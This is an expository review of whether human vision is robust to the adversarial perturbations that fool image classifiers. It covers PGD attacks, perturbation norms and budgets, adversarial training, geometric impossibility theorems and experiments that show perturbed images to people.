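# Is human vision robust to the small image perturbations that fool image classifiers?

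## Small perturbations, how their size is measured, and robust accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that networks that do well on new photographs still fail on altered copies that look identical to the originals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and gave a fast way to compute them.

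People generally see the same thing in the altered pictures as in the originals. Human vision has therefore become the standard example of a visual system that resists such changes, and it suggests that machines could learn to resist them too. Whether it supports this conclusion depends on how large the changes are and whether they were optimised to fool a machine or a person.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed by optimisation, that alters how a machine or animal classifies it. The change need not be invisible, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). If it had to be invisible, adversarial perturbations for people would be impossible in principle, since a person who changes their answer has perceived something different.

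### How an attack finds a perturbation

To a computer, an image is a list of D numbers. Networks trained on the photograph collection ImageNet commonly take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so D = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Image files usually store this range as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write perturbation sizes as fractions like 8/255, meaning eight steps on that scale.

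Call the image x, its correct label y, the classifier f and the perturbation δ. The attacker also needs a loss L, a number that is low when the classifier is right and confident. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The attack is then a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

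Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, a measure of the perturbation's size, and ε is the budget, the largest size the experimenter allows. Almost all of the literature uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is straight-line distance in D dimensions. Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attack instead holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

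No formula gives the exact maximum loss for a deep network, so attackers search for it. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, moves up the gradient to increase the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD central to both attack and defence.

1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point within the budget.
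2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list of D numbers, one for each pixel value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly.
3. Take a small step that raises the loss. Under ℓ∞, add a fixed amount α to every value with a positive gradient and subtract α from every value with a negative one. Under ℓ2, move a distance α along the gradient itself.
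4. Project back into the budget if the step has left it. Under ℓ∞, cut any change larger than ε back to ε. Under ℓ2, shrink the whole perturbation until its length is ε. Pixel values below 0 or above 1 go back to the nearest legal value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 to attack training images within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Ten steps of this size are enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Goodfellow's fast method amounts to a single ℓ∞ step of size ε.

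In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give the main reason that tiny changes can have large effects. When each of the D pixel values moves in the direction that raises the loss, the small effects add up, whereas under random noise most of them cancel. If the gradient had the same magnitude at every pixel value, then to a first approximation an aligned change would raise the loss by D times the effect of changing one value, while a random change of the same size would typically shift it by only √D times that effect. For a 224×224×3 image, the aligned change would have about 388 times the effect of the random one. Real gradients are uneven, so the ratio is smaller, but this difference is why resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an adversary.

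The maximisation above is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label. The attacker puts the target label in place of y and minimises the loss, which in PGD means flipping the sign of the gradient. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, found that targeted attacks on classifiers need only modestly larger perturbations than untargeted ones, and that the difference shrinks as image resolution rises. Targeted attacks are also more informative in tests on people, because a perturbation that merely spoils a picture can lower accuracy, but there is no particular reason it would push answers toward the one wrong category the experimenter picked.

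### White-box attacks and transfer attacks

Computing the gradient in step 2 normally requires the network's architecture and all of its parameters. An attack that uses this full knowledge of its target is called a white-box attack, and no one can yet carry one out on a human brain.

An experimenter can compute a perturbation on one system and try it on another, which is called a transfer attack. Perturbations often transfer between networks with different architectures or different training images, so they may also transfer to people. But transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box ones. If a transfer attack changes what people report, the worst possible perturbation within the same budget would change it at least as much, so the effect is a lower bound on sensitivity. If the attack changes nothing, people may be robust, or a different perturbation within the same budget might have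 had an effect.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing this exactly is intractable in general. Researchers therefore run an attack and measure the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the classifier mislabel some of those images.

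Many published defences scored well only because the attacks used to test them were badly tuned. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested over 50 published classifiers and found that 13 of them had a robust accuracy more than ten percentage points lower than reported. Their tool, AutoAttack, combines three white-box attacks with one that needs only the classifier's outputs, and the user has no settings to tune. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack at fixed budgets. Its best entry for CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes) at ℓ∞ 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

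All such scores assume that the attacked image still shows the same thing as the original, because an answer counts as wrong if it differs from the original image's label. The budget therefore has to be small enough to keep this true, and the benchmark's designers chose budgets with that aim. An attacked image that no longer clearly shows its original class is invalid, and its original label is a poor standard for judging either machines or people.

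An ordinary classifier, one whose training used unperturbed images only, has almost no robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues cite one that labelled 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.00% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The main remedy is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a maximisation inside a minimisation:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

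where θ stands for the network's parameters. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, attacks them with PGD using the network as it currently stands, updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, and goes on to the next batch, where the attack starts afresh against the changed network. Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of a regular one. The product is an adversarially trained classifier, which some papers call "robustified".

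Such a classifier has a training budget, which may differ from the budget used in a later experiment. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, trained networks at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, then used them to compute perturbations at budgets from 0.1 to 50. The description "a robust network with ε = 3" therefore does not specify how much the images in an experiment were altered.

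### Putting the budgets on one scale

Experiments on machines mostly report ℓ∞ budgets, and several of those on people and monkeys report ℓ2. A simple inequality connects them. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, each squared change is at most ε², the sum of all D of them is at most Dε², and so

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√D

with equality when every value changes by the full ε. For a 224×224×3 image √D is about 388, and for a 32×32×3 image it is about 55.4. The bound is also a fair guide to the sizes that occur, since ℓ∞ attacks tend to spread small changes over the whole picture. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, used it to pair an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 at 224×224 (at most 4.6 in ℓ2, which they round to 5) with an ℓ2 budget of 5, and report that the two are about equal in practice.

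The table lists the common budgets and a few reference points. For each ℓ∞ budget, the ℓ2 column gives the largest ℓ2 size it allows. The last column divides the ℓ2 size by √D to give the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per pixel value.

| Change | Image size | ℓ2 size | Average change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 | 32×32×3 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
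| One pixel turned from black to white | 32×32×3 | 1.73 | 8.0/255 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, the RobustBench budget for CIFAR-10 | 32×32×3 | 1.7 | 8/255 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 224×224×3 | 1.73 | 1.1/255 |
| Usual ℓ2 budget for adversarial training on ImageNet | 224×224×3 | 3 | 2.0/255 |
| ℓ∞ 4/255, the RobustBench budget for ImageNet | 224×224×3 | 6.1 | 4/255 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 224×224×3 | 12.2 | 8/255 |
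| ℓ2 30 | 224×224×3 | 30 | 20/255 |
| ℓ∞ 32/255 | 224×224×3 | 48.7 | 32/255 |
| Typical distance between two natural images | 224×224×3 | 130 | 85/255 |
| All-black image to all-white image | 224×224×3 | 388 | 255/255 |

The same ℓ2 size represents different amounts of change at different resolutions. If you enlarge a perturbed CIFAR-10 picture to 224 by 224 by turning each pixel into a seven-by-seven block of identical pixels, it looks the same when shown at the same size on a screen. But each changed pixel now appears 49 times, so a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.74 grows sevenfold to 12.2. The single flipped pixel, by contrast, has an ℓ2 size of 1.73 at either resolution, even though it covers a thousandth of the small picture and only a fifty-thousandth of the large one.

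Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore scale ℓ2 budgets with the square root of D, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report mean squared error, which is the square of the value in the last column. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so it needs no such correction, and RobustBench can apply 4/255 to every ImageNet classifier whatever its input size.

Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise begins to affect people's answers at an ℓ2 budget of roughly 30 at 224×224. On this scale, that is less than a quarter of the distance from one natural photograph to another, and about five times the ImageNet benchmark budget in ℓ2. The same average change in a CIFAR-10 picture would have an ℓ2 size of 4.3.

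Even the average does not show how an attacker spreads the change across the picture. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, an attacker can shift every pixel value by about 20/255, shift 15% of the values by 51/255 and leave the rest unchanged, or turn a black patch of 17 by 17 pixels white. An ℓ∞ budget of 20/255 permits only the first of these. None of these measures comes from the study of human vision, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call finding a norm that faithfully reflects human perception "a project in its own right".

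## The argument from human vision and the mathematical grounds for doubting it

Before anyone had a program that could recognise objects, researchers believed one was possible because the brain could do it. Elsayed and colleagues call this kind of support an existence proof, and the same reasoning applies to adversarial perturbations:

1. People classify natural photographs correctly, and they go on doing so under every perturbation within the budgets that benchmarks use.
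2. The human visual system is a physical system that works out its answers from the image. Whatever makes it resistant, a machine could in principle have an equivalent mechanism.
3. Therefore a classifier with high robust accuracy at those budgets is possible.

The conclusion is only that a robust classifier is possible. It includes no method for building one and no estimate of the resources required. People who use the argument often go further and claim that present classifiers have low robust accuracy because of a fault in their design or training, not because of a limit in the task itself.

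Few papers state the argument explicitly, but many rely on its first premise. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, say that much of the literature implicitly assumes that only large perturbations could fool human vision. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, list adversarial vulnerability as a limitation of networks compared with human vision. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, attribute the fascination with adversarial images to the belief that people are impervious to them.

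Elsayed and colleagues also consider the possibility that adversarial perturbations can fool the brain. If this were known conclusively, they suggest, researchers should perhaps spend less effort on making models robust and more on designing systems that stay secure even if some of their parts are not robust. This advice is practical and does not follow logically. If premise 1 is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true because a machine could be more robust than a brain.

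The dispute is about premise 1, since premise 2 is largely uncontroversial. The eye's resolution falls off away from the centre of gaze, so it discards some of the detail an attacker might change. But a machine can discard the same detail, and Elsayed and colleagues put a layer that blurs images this way in front of their networks.

### Three meanings of "humans are robust"

People may be robust to random noise. This is the easiest claim to test, because an experimenter can add noise to photographs and count the wrong answers. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people tolerate a good deal of noise, up to an ℓ2 size of about 30 at 224×224 pixels, but this is weak evidence that people can resist an optimised change. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite evidence that machines now tolerate some forms of noise better than people do.

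People may also be robust to perturbations computed for a machine. Most of the everyday evidence is of this kind. A researcher attacks a network, looks at the resulting picture and still sees a panda. Elsayed and colleagues note that the perturbation in that well-known example is smaller than 1/255, so an ordinary image file cannot store it. The researcher has in effect tried a very weak transfer attack on a person. Nobody would accept such a test for a classifier, and a network that resisted only perturbations made for other networks would get no credit for it on RobustBench.

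Robust accuracy corresponds to a much stronger claim, that no perturbation within the budget changes a person's answer, not even the one that would work best on that person. Premise 1 depends on this claim, which no one has tested because doing so would require a white-box attack on a brain.

People who looked at the images that Elsayed and colleagues made for as long as they liked were generally not fooled, and the paper offers two possible explanations. Signals that travel backwards and sideways in the visual cortex, which the attacked networks lack, may make people with unlimited viewing time fundamentally more robust. Alternatively, they may still be highly vulnerable, but to perturbations that an attack on such networks does not find. A failed transfer attack fits both explanations equally well.

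In a review of neural networks as models of the brain, Kriegeskorte (2015) raised the possibility that adversarial images for people might exploit the peculiarities of one brain, so that an image that fools one person would not fool another. To compute such an image, an attacker would need a complete map of that person's neural connections, which nobody has, and a random perturbation would almost never work. Ordinary tests would therefore not reveal these weaknesses even if everyone had them.

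Kriegeskorte argues that any learning system, natural or artificial, has to generalise from a limited set of examples to an enormous space of possible images, using built-in assumptions that are never perfect. It therefore appears "inevitable" to him that someone with full knowledge of such a system, including human vision, could construct images that fool it. This is an expectation rather than a proof, and it leaves out the size of the perturbation, on which premise 1 depends entirely.

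The network results Kriegeskorte reports only partly support the idea of private weaknesses. An image that fools one network often fools another with the same architecture and training images but different starting weights, though this effect mostly disappears when the training images differ. People have seen different things, which suggests some private weaknesses, but they also have similar brains and live among similar objects, which suggests some shared ones that a transfer attack could find. Kriegeskorte also points out that the fooling image would have to stay precisely fixed on the retina, whereas the eyes move constantly. A person who looks around freely might therefore resist a perturbation that would succeed if their eyes stayed still.

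The hypothesis is hard to refute at present because the failure of any transfer attack is compatible with it. But it predicts that a perturbation computed from recordings of one individual's neurons would affect that individual more than others.

### What counts as a human error

If the correct label for a picture is whatever people say it is, then people have a robust accuracy of 100% at every budget, and premise 1 is true by definition. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this by defining an adversarial image as one designed to cause a mistake, not one on which a machine differs from people. They compare this to asking whether a number is prime, which has an objective answer that a person guessing in a hurry will often get wrong. A perturbed photograph no longer records any real scene, so there is no such objective answer to check its label against, and an experimenter has to choose a standard.

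Researchers usually take the correct answer to be the label of the unperturbed image, as Elsayed and colleagues do for people and RobustBench does for machines. This label is fixed before the attack begins and is the same for every viewer. But it fails on invalid images, where the perturbation has changed what the picture shows, because a viewer who correctly reports the new content is marked wrong.

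Another standard for what a picture shows is the judgment of a viewer with unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues used it to argue that their perturbations, at an ℓ∞ size of 32/255, had not changed what the pictures showed, so people who misidentified them after a brief look had made real mistakes. But this standard can't be used to show that a viewer with unlimited time is wrong, because that viewer's judgment defines the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that a study that tries to fool people who have no time limit will need a better source of truth than human labelling.

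An experimenter can also compare each person's answers with those of the majority of other viewers. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, did this with 60 people and 1,008 synthetic images, each designed to make two adversarially trained classifiers give different answers. Participants chose between the two answers without a time limit, and ten people judged each image. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants on 85.0% to 86.8% of trials, depending on which classifier's images were used. By this standard, people were wrong on about one trial in seven, although nobody had optimised the images to fool them. A test of an attack on people has to allow for this background rate. Some of these errors probably occur because people are inconsistent in their own answers, so Reznik and colleagues tested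 consistency by showing each participant 30 of the images a second time.

To see how far the standards diverge, suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat to make people see a dog.

| Outcome | Label of the unperturbed image | Viewer with unlimited time | Majority of other viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answer "dog" after a glance and "cat" after a long look | The glance was an error | The glance was an error | An error only if the others had a long look |
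| One person answers "dog" after any amount of looking, and everyone else answers "cat" | Error | No error, if that person's own long look is the standard | Error |
| Everyone answers "dog" after any amount of looking | Error | No error | No error |

A majority vote would reveal the individual weaknesses that Kriegeskorte describes, but not a weakness that everyone shares. Of these standards, only the original label can reveal a shared weakness, and it is reliable only when the allowed perturbation is small. When large perturbations are allowed, there may be no correct answer to whether an attacker has fooled viewers into seeing a dog or has drawn one.

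### Errors in random noise and the adversarial errors near them

No one can search a person's visual system for adversarial perturbations, but under some conditions mathematics can show that they must exist. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from the error rate under random noise, which an experimenter can measure.

Suppose we add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each of a photograph's D pixel values. The noise has an ℓ2 size of about σ√D, which is large when D is large. But it typically moves the image by only about σ in any one fixed direction. Nearly all of the noise is in directions that make no difference to the classifier.

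Now suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. A noisy image lands on the wrong side if the noise carries it far enough in the one direction that leads straight to the boundary. If this happens to a share μ of the noisy images, with μ below one half, the distance d from the original photograph to the boundary is exactly

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve to its left. For μ = 1% it is −2.33. Ford and colleagues give an example at the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. With σ = 0.1 the noise has an ℓ2 size of about 5.5, and a linear classifier that misclassifies 1% of the noisy pictures has an error only 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer.

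Real classifiers do not have flat boundaries, and here the argument uses a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The familiar isoperimetric problem asks which shape encloses a given area with the least fence, and the answer is a circle. The Gaussian version asks which region, among all those that contain a given share of a Gaussian cloud of points, has the fewest other points of the cloud close to it. The answer is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other region of errors with the same share μ, however scattered or contorted, lies at least as close to the typical noisy image. So for every classifier that misclassifies a share μ of the noisy images,

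median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works.

People begin to make mistakes when the noise has an ℓ2 size of 30 at 224×224. At that resolution √D is about 388, so σ = 30/388 ≈ 0.077. If a viewer misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of a photograph, then at least half of the noisy versions lie within 2.33 × 0.077 ≈ 0.18 of an image that the viewer gets wrong. By the full form of the inequality, at least 99% lie within 0.36. For comparison, the usual ℓ2 budget for adversarial training on ImageNet is 3. Changing about 2,100 of the 150,528 pixel values by one step on the 0-to-255 scale produces a perturbation of size 0.18.

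Lowering the error rate only slightly raises the limit on the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error. At one error in 10,000 noisy images, that distance is at most 0.29, and at one in a million it is at most 0.37. To keep half of the noisy images more than 3 away from any error, a viewer would need an error rate of about one in 10³²⁹, which is effectively zero. The theorem therefore allows for a viewer who makes no errors, but not for one who makes a few errors that are all far from most noisy images.

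The theorem covers only the distance from a noisy image to an error, so Ford and colleagues measured the distance from clean photographs. They attacked several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers with PGD and found errors at roughly the distances that the flat-boundary formula predicts. In one ImageNet example, a classifier labelled a panda a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of samples with added noise of ℓ2 size 31.4. The formula predicted that the nearest image with that label would be 0.246 from the clean photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189. The formula was least accurate for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, whose errors were further away than predicted.

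### Whether the theorem applies to people

This theorem supports a weaker conclusion than Veerabadran and colleagues draw from it. They read it as covering any classifier, "human or machine", and suggest that people may inevitably have adversarial examples too, since people also make mistakes.

One gap is that the theorem requires a fixed set of errors, so each image must be either always classified correctly or always misclassified. People give different answers to the same image on different trials. If a viewer presses the wrong key at random on 1% of trials, they misclassify 1% of noisy images, but the theorem does not apply because no particular image is an error. It applies in full to a viewer who misreads the same 1% of noisy images every time, and we cannot tell these two viewers apart from their error rates alone.

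A stricter definition closes the gap by counting a noisy image as an error only if the person misclassifies it on more than half of its presentations. If μ is the share of such images, the theorem holds as before. Because distance depends so weakly on μ, even one such image in 10,000 would put half of the noisy images within 0.29 of an error. An experimenter could look for these errors by showing the same noisy images repeatedly, but no one could show a person enough images to rule out a rate of one in a million.

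The reasoning also works in reverse. Signals in the eye and brain vary so much on their own that changing 2,100 pixel values by one brightness step each seems unlikely to move a person from usually right to usually wrong. If it cannot, then noisy images that reliably mislead people must be extraordinarily rare, and people's errors on noisy images must come almost entirely from lapses and wavering. Variability from trial to trial could therefore be part of what protects human vision.

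The theorem also applies to one photograph at a time, whereas experiments usually report an average over many. An average error rate of 1% might come from one photograph in every hundred that people always get wrong, with no errors on the other 99. The argument therefore needs a check that people's errors are spread across many photographs. Ford and colleagues did a similar check for networks and found that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained and tested on noise with σ = 0.1 had an error rate of at least one in 1,000 on about 40% of the test pictures, so its errors were widely spread.

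The argument also moves from noisy photographs to clean ones, a step that no theorem or measurement supports for people. Ford and colleagues themselves describe a network for which the step fails. It classifies MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is black or white, and adversarial training had apparently taught it to round each pixel to one or the other. Rounding removes small changes to a clean digit, and the network resists them well. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, however, it labelled 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. Human vision might likewise be robust around clean images but poor in noise, so people's mistakes in noise do not show that they are vulnerable to small perturbations of ordinary photographs.

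### Impossibility results for clean images

A proof about clean images has to assume something about what images are like. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced images with points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. The classifier's task is to report which sphere a point lies on. One of their networks made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but PGD found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a given error rate on the inner sphere must have errors nearby, at an average distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows.

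If real photographs behaved like these spheres, people's occasional mistakes on clean pictures would be enough to prove human vision vulnerable. Gilmer and colleagues found that MNIST does not behave this way. They constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay an average distance of 6.59 away, compared with 1.3 for a real network with a 0.7% error rate. A small error rate on natural images is therefore compatible with considerable robustness. Even on the spheres, a simpler network with a suitable architecture and unlimited training data learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples. This shows, without relying on human vision, that a robust classifier can exist, at least for this task.

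Fawzi and colleagues make an assumption closer to real pictures. They suppose that a generator produces every natural image from a hidden code, which is a list of d random numbers from a standard bell curve. The generator must be smooth: when the code moves by some distance, the picture moves by at most L times as much. No class may contain more than half of the images. Then for any classifier whatever, the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of size η or less is at least

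1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

With η = 2L this comes to about 83%. If images are scaled to have the same average ℓ2 norm as their codes, a typical image has norm about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of size 2 is a fifth of that norm when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000. So if the generator is smooth and its code has enough dimensions, every classifier is vulnerable to relatively small perturbations. The bound tightens slowly as the number of classes grows.

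A companion theorem bears on whether perturbations transfer from machines to people. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, nearly as many images as before have a single perturbation that changes both classifiers' answers, with a loss of only 2δ. If a person and a machine disagreed on 5% of images, at least 73% of images would have a shared perturbation of size 2L or less. The theorem guarantees that this perturbation exists but gives no way to find it. This counts somewhat against the idea that machines don't share most human weaknesses, although the theorem also allows the brain to have weaknesses of its own.

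For real data, the bound leaves much more room for robustness. Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with d = 100 to CIFAR-10. The bound guarantees that, for a quarter of the pictures, a perturbation of at most a tenth of the picture's ℓ2 size will change the label. For a uniform mid-grey picture of that resolution, a tenth is about 2.8, more than five times the benchmark's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The adversarially trained classifier they tested was fooled by perturbations about a fiftieth of the size the bound permits, so a person could be far more robust than that classifier without contradicting the theorem.

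The theorem also uses "robustness" in an unusual sense. Any change of answer counts as a failure, whether or not the new answer is correct, and the perturbed picture in the proof is one that the generator could have produced. If a small change in the code turns a realistic cat into a realistic dog, a viewer who names both correctly counts as fooled, even though the second answer is wrong only when judged by the original label.

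Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small perturbations exist that fool people too, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with a long code. Anyone who already believes that people are robust can therefore reject the generator, and there are independent reasons to do so. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) objects that the theorem needs images of different classes to have neighbouring codes, and that it fails if real images occupy a low-dimensional set with breaks in it. A generator that uses a separate function for each class has such breaks. It need not produce a gradual series of realistic pictures from cat to dog, and without one the theorem sets no useful limit on how robust a person or a machine can be.

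## Perturbations made with ordinary classifiers and shown to people

Mathematics does not settle whether small perturbations of ordinary photographs can fool people, so researchers have looked for such perturbations by experiment. The simplest method is a transfer attack, in which researchers make perturbations that fool ordinary classifiers and then show the perturbed images to people. Elsayed and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet done this thoroughly.

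### Perturbed pictures seen at a glance

The researchers designed the attack to have the best chance of working on a person. They attacked ten networks together, because a perturbation that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool a new one. They also computed the gradient through the eye-like blurring layer in front of each network, so that the attack would not use up its limited pixel changes on detail a viewer could not see.

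The photographs came from ImageNet and belonged to three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The attack pushed each picture towards the other category in its pair, with an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, eight times the one in the ImageNet benchmark. The experimenters kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks. Viewers could see the perturbation, and even random noise of that size can cause mistakes, so comparing perturbed pictures with clean ones would prove little.

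Each of the 38 participants looked at a cross on a screen 61 cm away. A picture replaced the cross for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then ten high-contrast random patterns appeared for 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, cut short the brain's processing of the picture. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The pictures were of four kinds:

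- a clean photograph
- the same photograph with the adversarial perturbation added
- the same photograph with that perturbation turned upside down
- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two answers with a budget of 40/255

The control is the upside-down perturbation, which has the same size and nearly the same statistics as the original but no longer lines up with the photograph. Two networks that were not used to make the pictures produced the targeted answer for 57% to 89% of pictures with the adversarial perturbation and at most 1.5% with the upside-down one.

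Both answers were wrong for the aeroplane-type pictures, so if the perturbation had only degraded the picture, people would have chosen each answer half the time. They chose the targeted answer significantly more than half the time in all three pairs of categories, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes.

When the correct answer was available, the perturbation increased errors. Veerabadran and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2023 and estimated that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control (95% confidence interval). Most participants were less accurate with the adversarial perturbation than with the control. This was true of 22 of 35 people in the cat and dog sessions, 16 of 24 in the spider and snake sessions, and 23 of 32 in the broccoli and cabbage sessions.

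The accuracy of the two additional networks on the same pictures fell to between 6% and 17%. In slides for a September 2018 talk, Elsayed and colleagues concluded that people are much more robust than networks, even when people only glance at the pictures.

Veerabadran and colleagues point out a weakness in the control. The attack often changes the picture along the object's edges and may hide the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog. When the same perturbation is turned upside down, it falls elsewhere and leaves those parts visible. Some of the extra errors could therefore occur because the attack hides those parts. The pictures for which both answer choices were wrong do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that the perturbation carries information about the target category.

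### Viewing time and feedback in the brain

Elsayed and colleagues reported that the pictures generally did not fool people who had no time limit, but they had little data to support this. They invited readers to look at the pictures printed in the paper, and they surveyed 13 people about one perturbed picture of a spider. None of the 13 called it a snake after a long look, while four of the six participants who had seen it only briefly did.

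Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task in a larger online test, with 50 people and no time limit, and got a less clear result. Participants made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The difference is statistically reliable, but concealment may again explain some of it.

Error rates alone do not show whether extra time makes people less sensitive to a perturbation. Suppose the strength of a viewer's evidence for the correct answer follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation 1, and the viewer answers wrongly whenever it falls below zero. The error rate is then Φ(−m), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A perturbation that weakens the evidence by s raises the error rate to Φ(s − m).

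With s = 0.2, a viewer's error rate of 25% rises to 32%, but an error rate of 1% rises only to 1.7%. The perturbation weakens the evidence equally in both cases, but it adds fewer errors when the viewer has plenty of evidence.

In the test without a time limit, the rise from 8.9% to 13.5% corresponds to s ≈ 0.24. For brief viewing, a rise of 6.5 points, the middle of the confidence interval, gives an s between 0.19 and 0.25 if the control error rate was between 15% and 25%. On this rough model, extra time made people more accurate but no less sensitive to the perturbation relative to their noise. The comparison is clearly flawed because one experiment took place in a laboratory with three pairs of categories and the other online with one pair, but it counts against the idea that the effect depends on a short glimpse.

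Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the resistance they believed they had seen came either from feedback in the brain or from the attack's failure to transfer to people. The visual cortex has many times more connections from later stages back to earlier ones than connections running forwards. A glimpse followed by a mask leaves time for little more than a single forward pass through the brain, whereas a longer look lets feedback correct the first impression. If feedback protects people, engineers could try to build the same protection into a classifier.

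If the attack fails to transfer, perturbations made with more brain-like networks might fool people even after a long look. Feedback would then change which perturbations fool a person, without necessarily making the person harder to fool.

Viewing time is a poor way to decide between these explanations because it changes several things at once. A viewer cannot look around in 63 milliseconds. With more time, people can look directly at different parts of the picture, gather more evidence and think about what they see. More time also helps with pictures that are not adversarial. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* reports that people trade speed against accuracy on such pictures, which had altered colour, blur or added noise.

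A better test would compute perturbations on two equally accurate sets of networks, one with feedback and one without, and show people images with each kind of perturbation for various lengths of time. If feedback protects people, both kinds should lose their effect as viewing time grows. If instead the original attack failed to transfer, the perturbations from the networks with feedback should still affect people at longer viewing times.

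### Guessing the machine's answer

A weak influence can also show up without time pressure if people must answer a question that the picture's obvious content does not settle. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess what it had answered. They ran eight experiments, seven with 200 people each and one with 400.

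Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that an algorithm had evolved until a network confidently labelled them as an object, such as a bagel. Others looked like television static. The pictures also included handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures. Most of the pictures did not resemble slightly altered photographs at all.

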